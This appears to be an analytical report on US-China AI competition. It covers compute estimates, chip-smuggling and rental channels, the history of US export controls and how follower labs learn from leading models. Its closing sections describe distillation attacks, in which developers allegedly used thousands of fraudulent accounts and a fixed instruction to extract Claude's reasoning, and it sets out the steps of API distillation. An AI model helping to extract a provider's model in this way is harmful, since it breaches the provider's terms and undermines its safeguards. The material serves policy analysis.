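80,000 Hours says renting is the largest channel but gives no figure. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it.

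The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Chris McGuire calls them banned chips in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, while Fist and colleagues cite the case as an example of legal access through a cloud service. Nvidia could not sell the chips to a Chinese company, but the rules let Chinese companies rent such chips abroad. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

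This channel is now shrinking. Since November, exporters have needed an American licence to supply a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). AI servers usually hold eight chips, so the 300 servers in Malaysia would have about three times that much computing power if they contained H100s. Most estimates of Chinese compute given here date from before the rule took effect.

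Smuggling is the hardest channel to measure because investigators find only some of the smugglers. 80,000 Hours describes a network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some of them relabelled with a made-up brand. Fist and colleagues price an advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that sum would buy between 300 and 800 servers. One Chinese team rented as many as 300 for a single project. After Malaysia started requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, which suggests that the smuggling trade had been much larger than the known cases. In November, Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reported that B300 chips had turned up in a data centre used by the state-owned China Telecom.

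Chinese companies can also have chips made abroad through intermediaries. Fist and colleagues say the US government has chosen not to enforce rules that would stop TSMC and Samsung from making AI chips for companies in third countries that may be fronts for Chinese firms. They don't estimate how many chips China gets this way.

### Three ratios

About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These shares are based on where the chips are, not who uses them, so China's share excludes any computing power that ByteDance rents in Norway.

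Fist and colleagues, citing unpublished work, estimate that the United States has access to ten times as much compute as China. Spending gives a rough check on that ratio. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies will invest $764 billion in 2026, about 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for four Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimated that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without sanctions. If both estimates are right, the American companies would get about 12 times as much compute, though some of this investment goes on things other than AI.

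The sixteenfold advantage comes from IFP. ChinaTalk describes it as how much more compute the top American laboratories have than their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese rent abroad. 80,000 Hours applies the figure to the two countries as a whole, and Heffernan applies it to training compute. ChinaTalk's version fits best with the tenfold national figure, because American compute is concentrated in a few companies. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that each of America's technology giants has a larger number of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined.

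Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, are short of capital as well as computing power, Chan told Congress. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if Washington lifted every export control, they couldn't afford to match American purchases soon.

### From sixteenfold to 13 months

IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how AI capabilities have scaled with compute in the past. Each step up in capability has required multiplying compute, so the useful unit is the doubling. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25 months per doubling. For an advantage of R times, the lead in months is

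3.25 × log₂(R)

The same formula gives very different leads for the other ratios:

| What the ratio compares | American advantage | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips located in each country | 7 times | 9 months |
| Compute each country has access to | 10 times | 11 months |
| Compute the leading laboratories have access to | 16 times | 13 months |
| Compute each country makes in 2026 | 43 to 111 times | 18 to 22 months |

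Only the sixteenfold row is IFP's own estimate. The last row shows roughly what would happen if China had only as many chips as it makes now and did no copying. The table also shows that moderate changes in chip supply have little effect. If Chinese laboratories lost half their compute, they would fall only another 3.25 months behind.

The formula depends on China getting better methods as soon as America does. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 13 months is about 15 points, so a doubling of compute is worth just under four. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity the world adds doubles every nine months. If a leading laboratory's compute grew at that rate, it would gain about five points a year from the extra compute, and the other nine would have to come from better algorithms, data and training. A Chinese laboratory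 would trail by more than 13 months if it received those improvements late, and by less if it had better methods of its own.

Past doublings of compute may also be a poor guide to how much progress future ones will bring. Qian cites an estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis that pretraining will fall from 67 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7 per cent in late 2026, while later stages of training rise from 5 per cent to 55 per cent. A doubling spent mostly on reinforcement learning might bring more or less progress than one spent on pretraining.

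RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than individual training runs. A laboratory with a sixteenth of its rival's chips can put a larger share of them into one model by running fewer experiments and serving fewer customers. Its best model would then be closer to the frontier than the chip ratio suggests.

This affects how much of China's progress people attribute to copying. Epoch AI's average observed gap is seven months, six less than the 13 IFP expects from compute. IFP attributes about 6.5 months to distillation, and ChinaTalk says it checked that figure against experiments by DeepSeek. If the right compute ratio were ten, the expected gap would be 11 months, four more than observed. With a ratio of seven, the difference would be two months. Chinese laboratories could also have closed some of the gap by concentrating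 their chips on fewer models.

### How China could overcome the shortage

Optimists about Huawei's factories expect the company to meet half of Chinese demand for AI chips in 2028. If it did, and China could still import the other half, Huawei's chips would double China's supply, which is worth 3.25 months by IFP's conversion. They would help China more if America cut off its supply completely. Even if China met all its demand, it could still have fewer chips than America, because companies with little money demand fewer chips.

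The Institute for Progress doubts that Huawei will get that far, and expects even its peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make its own chips in large numbers in the early 2030s if America enforces its controls as poorly as it has so far, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. The project accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI came only in the 2030s. People who agree about how many chips Huawei will make can therefore disagree about whether the shortage will matter, depending on whether they expect those advances in 2028 or 2035.

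China has a clear lead in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with 54 in the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Cheap power makes inefficient chips less of a burden. Qian replies that power can't replace missing chips and memory, and a rough calculation supports her. Even if Huawei's chips needed ten kilowatts to match each B300, a deliberately high figure, its entire 2026 output would draw at most 1.6 gigawatts, so China has already added far more capacity than its chips can use.

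The better argument from electricity is that American companies might not be able to power all their chips. If 6.89 million B300-equivalents need two kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 14 gigawatts, a quarter of the capacity the United States added in 2025. Some of the chips would go abroad, but any that American companies couldn't power would add nothing to the American lead. The AI Futures Project, however, expects the United States to find enough power through 2028.

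A method that halves the compute needed for training lets a Chinese laboratory reach a given level of ability sooner, but its relative disadvantage stays the same if American laboratories adopt the method too. To cancel a sixteenfold disadvantage in compute, Chinese methods would have to be 16 times as efficient as American ones and remain secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* finds that followers sometimes reproduce a breakthrough with several times less compute. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, for example, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch thinks this is probably not enough to close the gap.

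More compute also lets American laboratories test more ideas. The AI Futures Project modelled a 1,000-fold increase in research talent with compute held constant and found that it made progress only 25 times faster. The model describes a future with automated researchers, so it is weak evidence about today's laboratories. But if the result is even roughly right, two to four times as many good researchers would not make up for China's shortage of chips.

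China could gain the most by concentrating its compute in one project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 15 per cent of the world's advanced chips and the government puts two-thirds of them into a single national project. That project would have 10 per cent of world compute, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company. The American company would have only one and a half to two times as much compute, a lead of two to three months by IFP's conversion. If China's share of chips were instead 10 per cent, as Bogaart and colleagues now estimate, the American company would have about two to three times as much, a lead of four to five months.

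Those figures assume that the chips work well together. China's stock mixes Ascends, Nvidia data-centre chips and graphics cards, spread over many sites, and training one model across all of them would waste much of their computing power. The government would also have to take chips from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which use them to serve customers. The United States could concentrate its own chips in response, which would bring the ratio back towards the national figure of seven or ten.

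## What changed after each US export control on chips

The US government has tightened or loosened its export controls on chips at least ten times since October 2022, and each change is a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on American chips. Effects can show up in sales and customs figures within months, but they take longer to appear in Chinese models, and by then other causes are harder to rule out.

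### Chips designed to fit the rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

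The October 2022 rule required a licence to export to China any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling versions of its two best chips in China, the A800 and H800, with slower data exchange but the same speed on AI calculations. RAND attributes this workaround to errors in the rule's specifications. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. In its first year, the rule therefore did little to limit the computing power Chinese companies could buy, although slower connections made it harder to combine chips for a large training run.

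A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. BIS also restricted weaker chips with high performance for their area, so that buyers couldn't combine several of them to get around the limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, or 15 per cent of the H100's. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, which makes it good at running trained models and at generating the long chains of reasoning that newer models rely on. RAND complains that officials took months to act on warnings about it.

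The 2023 rule also covered chips sent to other countries for companies with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly cover renting chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were suddenly among the top importers of advanced American AI chips, as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. At least part of the rule's effect was therefore to change where Chinese companies used American chips.

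### Memory and the factories

On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive American technology (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). News of the memory restrictions had leaked in July. RAND says Chinese companies used the five months in between to stockpile enough memory for the next few years.

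Comparing Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 therefore shows little about the rule's effect, which depends on whether Chinese factories can make enough memory before the stockpiles run out. In 2026 they supplied the memory for only about a sixth of Huawei's AI chips.

In the largest known breach, TSMC manufactured about three million AI chip dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. RAND estimates that they gave China as much computing power as a million H100s. Estimates of smuggling at the time were in the tens of thousands of chips.

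In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless its designer had approval or could show that it was not. The rule came too late to affect the chips Huawei already had.

### Three reversals and a permit

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies were generally due to comply by 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce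 the rule.

Dropping the rule left exporters unsure whether Washington would stop them from supplying Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. About a year later, the Commerce Department announced that it would enforce the licence requirement, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Data centres could keep the chips they had already received, but it is unclear how many they had.

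The H20 ban lasted only three months. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. The administration relented in July and later agreed to license sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. But Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, so sales barely recovered. The episode is good evidence of what a ban costs Nvidia, but it was too short to show much about how a ban affects Chinese models.

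In the same month, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips, after Washington had threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia itself. Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, the clearest measured effect of any step in this history. The return of the H20 is unlikely to explain the fall, since so few were sold. However, customs figures cover only declared goods, and smugglers may have found other routes. Chinese companies can also rent servers that stay in Malaysia. Chinese developers therefore lost much less than 80 per cent of the computing power they got through the region.

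### The H200 offer

The biggest relaxation of the controls made it possible to sell the H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. From 15 January 2026 it would decide case by case, provided that sales to China were no more than half of American sales, American customers faced no delays, an independent American laboratory tested the chips, and Chinese buyers screened anyone who would use them remotely.

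The new policy applied only to chips going to China. If a Chinese company wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still apply a presumption of denial.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the relaxation cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, so the best chip available to China became nearly seven times as powerful. But Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying H200s, and they bought graphics cards instead. The relaxation therefore can't show how a large supply of H200s would have affected Chinese models.

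### Rented chips

The November 2026 rule finally dealt with renting computing power. BIS set the licensing limit at 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The limit applies to data centres anywhere in the world, but only if the supplier knows that a Chinese company will get that much computing power.

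Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule's measures against evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A company outside China that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf counts as Chinese. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the supplier must presume that the chips are for a prohibited use. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media platforms.

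A Chinese company could still rent just under the limit at several unconnected data centres. That would work for serving customers, because each request can go to a different site, but a large pretraining run needs its chips to work together. Smaller runs would still be possible. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take 750 H100s about five months. But Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is much larger, with about three trillion parameters compared with V3's 671 billion.

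Within days, Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare computing power. This suggests the rule has reduced Chinese use of American chips, at least for now. Moonshot has been trying to rent more chips in Europe, where the same limit applies.

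The new rule's effect on models is still mostly a forecast. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but delayed it. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but one of Reuters' sources said that better American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The source also said that the rule could delay the model further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The dates support Reuters' version, because the rule took effect only on 19 November and BIS has since given some data centres already serving Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

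Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months, and someone familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all its foreign compute could stretch this to a year or more. The same person expects Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027, about six months late. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, a six-month delay would correspond to losing about 70 per cent of Moonshot's compute. That is plausible for a company so dependent on foreign data centres. But the forecast is anonymous, and people close to a company have a motive to blame its delays on US restrictions.

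The rule may also be legally weak. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. It now claims that renting to Chinese companies has been covered since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A data-centre company could use both points to challenge the rule in court.

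### The rules in December 2026

In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that a listed company owns, which would have made it harder to use an unlisted subsidiary as a front. This was one of its broader measures, but BIS has never enforced it. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year, as the Federal Register (2025) records. The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to the list of later rules in PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). Chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

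| Transaction | Treatment in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips above the H200's class to China | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| H200-class chips to users in China | Licence needed, decided case by case, with sales capped at half of American sales |
| Advanced chips for a Chinese company's data centre abroad | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| Renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company | Licence needed, decided case by case |
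| Renting less than that | No licence, unless Chinese companies are the data centre's main users |
| Advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for American-owned recipients |
| High-bandwidth memory to China | Restricted since December 2024 |
| Sales to unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies | Extra restrictions suspended until 10 January 2027 |

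BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January and could still change it.

### Why none of these tests is clean

Measuring a rule's effect requires an estimate of how Chinese AI would have developed over the same months without it. Stockpiling hides the effect at first, as the memory rule shows. The effect also changes over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best chips doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, a buyer limited to one type of chip would fall behind by a factor of seven per chip in four years, but a study that ended after one year would find a gap of only 1.6 times.

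Enforcement has varied too. The rule on Chinese subsidiaries abroad was much weaker between May 2025 and the weekend announcement a year later, even though officials were still supposed to presume refusal under the January 2026 text. TSMC's breach added far more computing power than smugglers are thought to have moved. If Chinese models kept improving in those years, that may reflect how badly the controls worked in practice rather than what well-enforced controls could do.

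Other events also happened close to the rules. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, setting off a rush in China to build similar models. DeepSeek released R1 a week after the AI Diffusion rule. The November 2026 rule came while Anthropic and OpenAI were tightening their defences against distillation. Kyle Chan told VOA that those defences take effect sooner than limits on renting, because Chinese companies use American models' answers in the later stages of training, while the limits mainly hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. So either the rule or the defences could cause a delay in the next few months, and both may already be hurting GLM-5.5.

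Events also influence when Washington tightens its controls. The November rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang soon returned to his post. When a rule follows a scandal, suppliers and data centres were probably already becoming more careful. Tom's Hardware reports that earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies.

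American developers are a partial comparison group for Chinese ones, since most worldwide advances reach both. The gap between them was longest after GPT-4, when the controls were new, and has averaged seven months since 2023. The smaller gap since then doesn't show that the controls had no lasting effect, because Chinese companies were also recovering from a late start and learning from American models, both of which would have narrowed it. Without the controls, the gap might have closed completely or stayed much the same.

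### Whether the controls backfire

Huang says Nvidia has lost its Chinese market because of the controls. His solution, as 80,000 Hours summarises it, is to sell China more Nvidia chips so that its developers keep using American technology. A ban gives Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Those customers then adapt their software to Huawei's chips, which makes the chips more useful to the next buyer. If Huawei eventually exports complete systems, America loses influence in other countries as well.

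DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's, and both DeepSeek and Z.ai are working with Huawei on systems for training models. Chan thinks this shift could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

Jin and colleagues looked for another side effect, a shift towards open models. They counted how often developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, copied language-model projects to build on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copying rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference is about one extra copy per project every seven or eight weeks. This gap was largest around the export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power.

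The study establishes an association and claims no more. Chinese developers may have been reacting to new models released around the same time, and more copying doesn't mean better models. But the result fits the critics' view that restrictions encourage Chinese developers to build things they can run and change without American permission.

The main objection to Huang's argument is that Beijing wanted independence anyway. Jin and colleagues note that technological self-reliance was already a national priority in the Five-Year Plan for 2016 to 2020, before any of these chip controls. When Washington offered the H20 again and then the H200, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. Selling more chips evidently doesn't guarantee that China will stay dependent on them. Huang could reply that Beijing became this wary only after Washington had shown it might cut off supplies, and the history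 since 2022 can't settle which view is right.

DeepSeek developed R1 using H800s, which the first version of the rules allowed, although many people concluded from the model's release in January 2025 that the controls had failed. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after the release, partly because DeepSeek claimed a training cost of only $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, and excluded earlier research and experiments.

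RAND argues that controls limit the number of Chinese models, experiments and users more than the quality of the best model. It expects the main American advantage to come from using far more AI systems across the economy. Chatbot use is consistent with this. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, though ChatGPT also had a head start and a larger foreign market.

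RAND explains why DeepSeek's success doesn't refute the controls, but it also concedes a good deal, because limiting how many customers a rival can serve does little to address the worry that the rival will obtain one model capable of serious cyberattacks. In spring 2025, RAND predicted that China would probably match American models that year. Chinese models remained months behind, so the controls, or something else, held them back more than RAND expected. RAND also thought the controls might have more effect as training runs grew, since matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. The delay Moonshot expects would be an example of this effect.

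Both sides have interests beyond Nvidia's sales and the American laboratories' wish for weaker competitors. David Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies, according to a New York Times investigation cited by 80,000 Hours. He says ethics officials approved his position. Tighter controls would also leave more chips for American AI companies to buy. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, so an American company will probably buy a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China.

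Both sides will have better evidence in 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that it will be a critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable through long training runs while performing nearly as well as the leading Western systems. If Z.ai or DeepSeek trains a flagship model entirely on Chinese chips and stays six or seven months behind, Huang's warning about substitution will look much stronger. If Moonshot's Kimi K4 arrives six months late, that would support defenders of the controls, unless the delay is explained by Moonshot's loss of training data from American models.

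## How followers learn from the leader's models and research

Chinese developers get more than chips from the United States. A company that goes second can see which ideas worked, hire people who understand them, buy data after the price has dropped, and train its own models on the outputs of the leader's models. This fast-following makes progress cheaper. The more a follower gains from it, the more the leader can slow the follower by withholding models and research.

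### Ideas, people and data

A frontier laboratory spends much of its compute on ideas that fail, and can't be sure that any will succeed. Once it announces a success, its rivals know the search is worth the compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after Roger Bannister first did in 1954.

The time from announcement to copy varies a lot. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size built to match it, two years later. Meta had plenty of compute, so the delay may have reflected its priorities as much as the difficulty. Reasoning models spread fastest. OpenAI released a first version of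 o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, a tenth of its rough guess for o1.

Followers didn't need distillation to reproduce AlphaFold 2 or GPT-3. The academics trained on known protein structures, and Meta trained on ordinary text. R1 is less clear, because OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, in a memo to Congress quoted by TechInformed. But being able to query a model doesn't guarantee a quick copy, since OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 throughout the 14 months that Chinese companies took to surpass it.

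Followers still need time and money. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader moved further ahead. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They could have skipped most of those experiments if they had learned exactly what to do from American research.

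Some of the most useful knowledge never appears in a paper. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Senate that an important research secret may fit into a single sentence. She added that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers (Toner, 2026). But researchers move in both directions, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring therefore probably helps the United States more, though one person returning to China could still save a laboratory there months of work.

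Followers can also wait for data and training environments to get cheaper, then spend the savings on something else. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example, the price falls to a tenth. This could matter a good deal, because Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Followers also don't need to deceive anyone to do this. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

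### How distillation works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. They trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to each possible answer. Probabilities of 70 per cent dog, 25 per cent wolf and 5 per cent cat give the student more information about a picture than the label "dog" alone.

A company using a rival's model through an API usually gets only text, so it uses a simpler method:

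1. It writes or collects tasks that need a particular skill, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the repaired program.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers, one fragment of text (a token) at a time.

For a task x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

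−Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gave a 50 per cent chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave a 1 per cent chance adds 4.6. The largest penalties therefore fall where the student least expected what the teacher did.

Training on a teacher model's answers saves compute because the student model skips failed attempts. Suppose the student can solve a hard problem once in 100 tries. Reinforcement learning would need about 100 attempts to find one success to learn from. A teacher that solves the same problem four times out of five provides a success in one or two requests, and those attempts run on American chips.

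*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes developers also using a stronger model to remove errors from their training data and to grade another model's work. Simple arithmetic can be checked without a frontier model, but it is much harder to judge whether a model has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking any of its features. A follower without a good grader can't easily train a model to do such translations.

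Distillation works best when the teacher's answer contains the steps that matter and somebody can check the result. This is true of mathematics with written reasoning and of much programming, where the answer includes the code changes and a test can show whether they work. Factual knowledge is harder to transfer, because the student learns only the facts that appear in the teacher's answers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distils from its larger ones, often do worse on tests that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

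Long tasks require a model to notice its mistakes and recover, because even a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. A student model trained mostly on its teacher's successful attempts gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Epoch AI cites, says that reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation gives that training a better starting point but doesn't replace it.

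### What the experiments found

The best-known results come from DeepSeek, which in January 2025 used answers from R1 to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares their scores, in per cent, on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader and easier mathematics test (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
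| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored less than five points below R1 on MATH but 22 points below it on GPQA. The smallest student still scored 83.9 on MATH, but on GPQA it did little better than the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Looking only at MATH would therefore lead an analyst to overestimate how much of R1's knowledge distillation can put into a tiny model.

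DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled version scored much higher than that one in competition mathematics (72.6 against 47 on AIME) and modestly higher in science (62.1 against 55 on GPQA). This is the most direct evidence of what distillation adds, because both versions started from the same model.

Epoch AI calculated from the distilled models' scores that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score at least a hundredfold. For evidence on broader ability, Epoch looked at Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it could account for at most a sixfold reduction. Epoch tentatively concludes that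 distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a wide range of skills.

DeepSeek's largest student model was far smaller than today's best Chinese models, and it learned from a much stronger teacher. A student close to its teacher's level has less to gain. CNAS says a proper test at the frontier would require training a Chinese developer's model twice, once with American models' answers and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

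### What American companies say they found

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax concentrated on programming and software tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Among other things, DeepSeek asked Claude to do grading tasks and to write politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions.

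Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. A third of that would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, not orders of magnitude more, as CNAS argues. The exchanges were also split very unevenly among the companies. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it got only 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. The February figures are therefore strong evidence that MiniMax used Claude heavily, but weak evidence that DeepSeek depended on it.

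Anthropic later reported larger numbers. In June it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covered operations the company had disrupted over the previous months. Anthropic now attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added. Anthropic also attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and 3.4 million to Z.ai in June and July.

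Alibaba's exchanges came from about 3,500 accounts, with roughly 43,000 exchanges per account, far more than people could type. The accounts also shared one fixed instruction designed to obtain Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). This supports Anthropic's claim that somebody was collecting training data, but it doesn't show how much the data helped.

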